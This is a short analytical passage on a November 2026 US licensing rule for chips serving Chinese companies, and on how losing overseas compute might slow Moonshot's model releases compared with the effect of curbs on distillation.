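A more severe test began on 19 November 2026, when a US rule took effect requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its overseas chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

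Moonshot's staff know their own work, so the forecast deserves some weight. They evidently do not expect to make up for the lost chips by thinking harder. But a release can be late because the company is slower to find improvements, or because the final training run takes twice as long on fewer chips, and only the first delay would show that hardware speeds up discovery. American companies were also trying to stop others from training on their models' answers. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether losing the chips or losing those answers did more harm, unless Chinese companies publish how many experiments they ran and the results.
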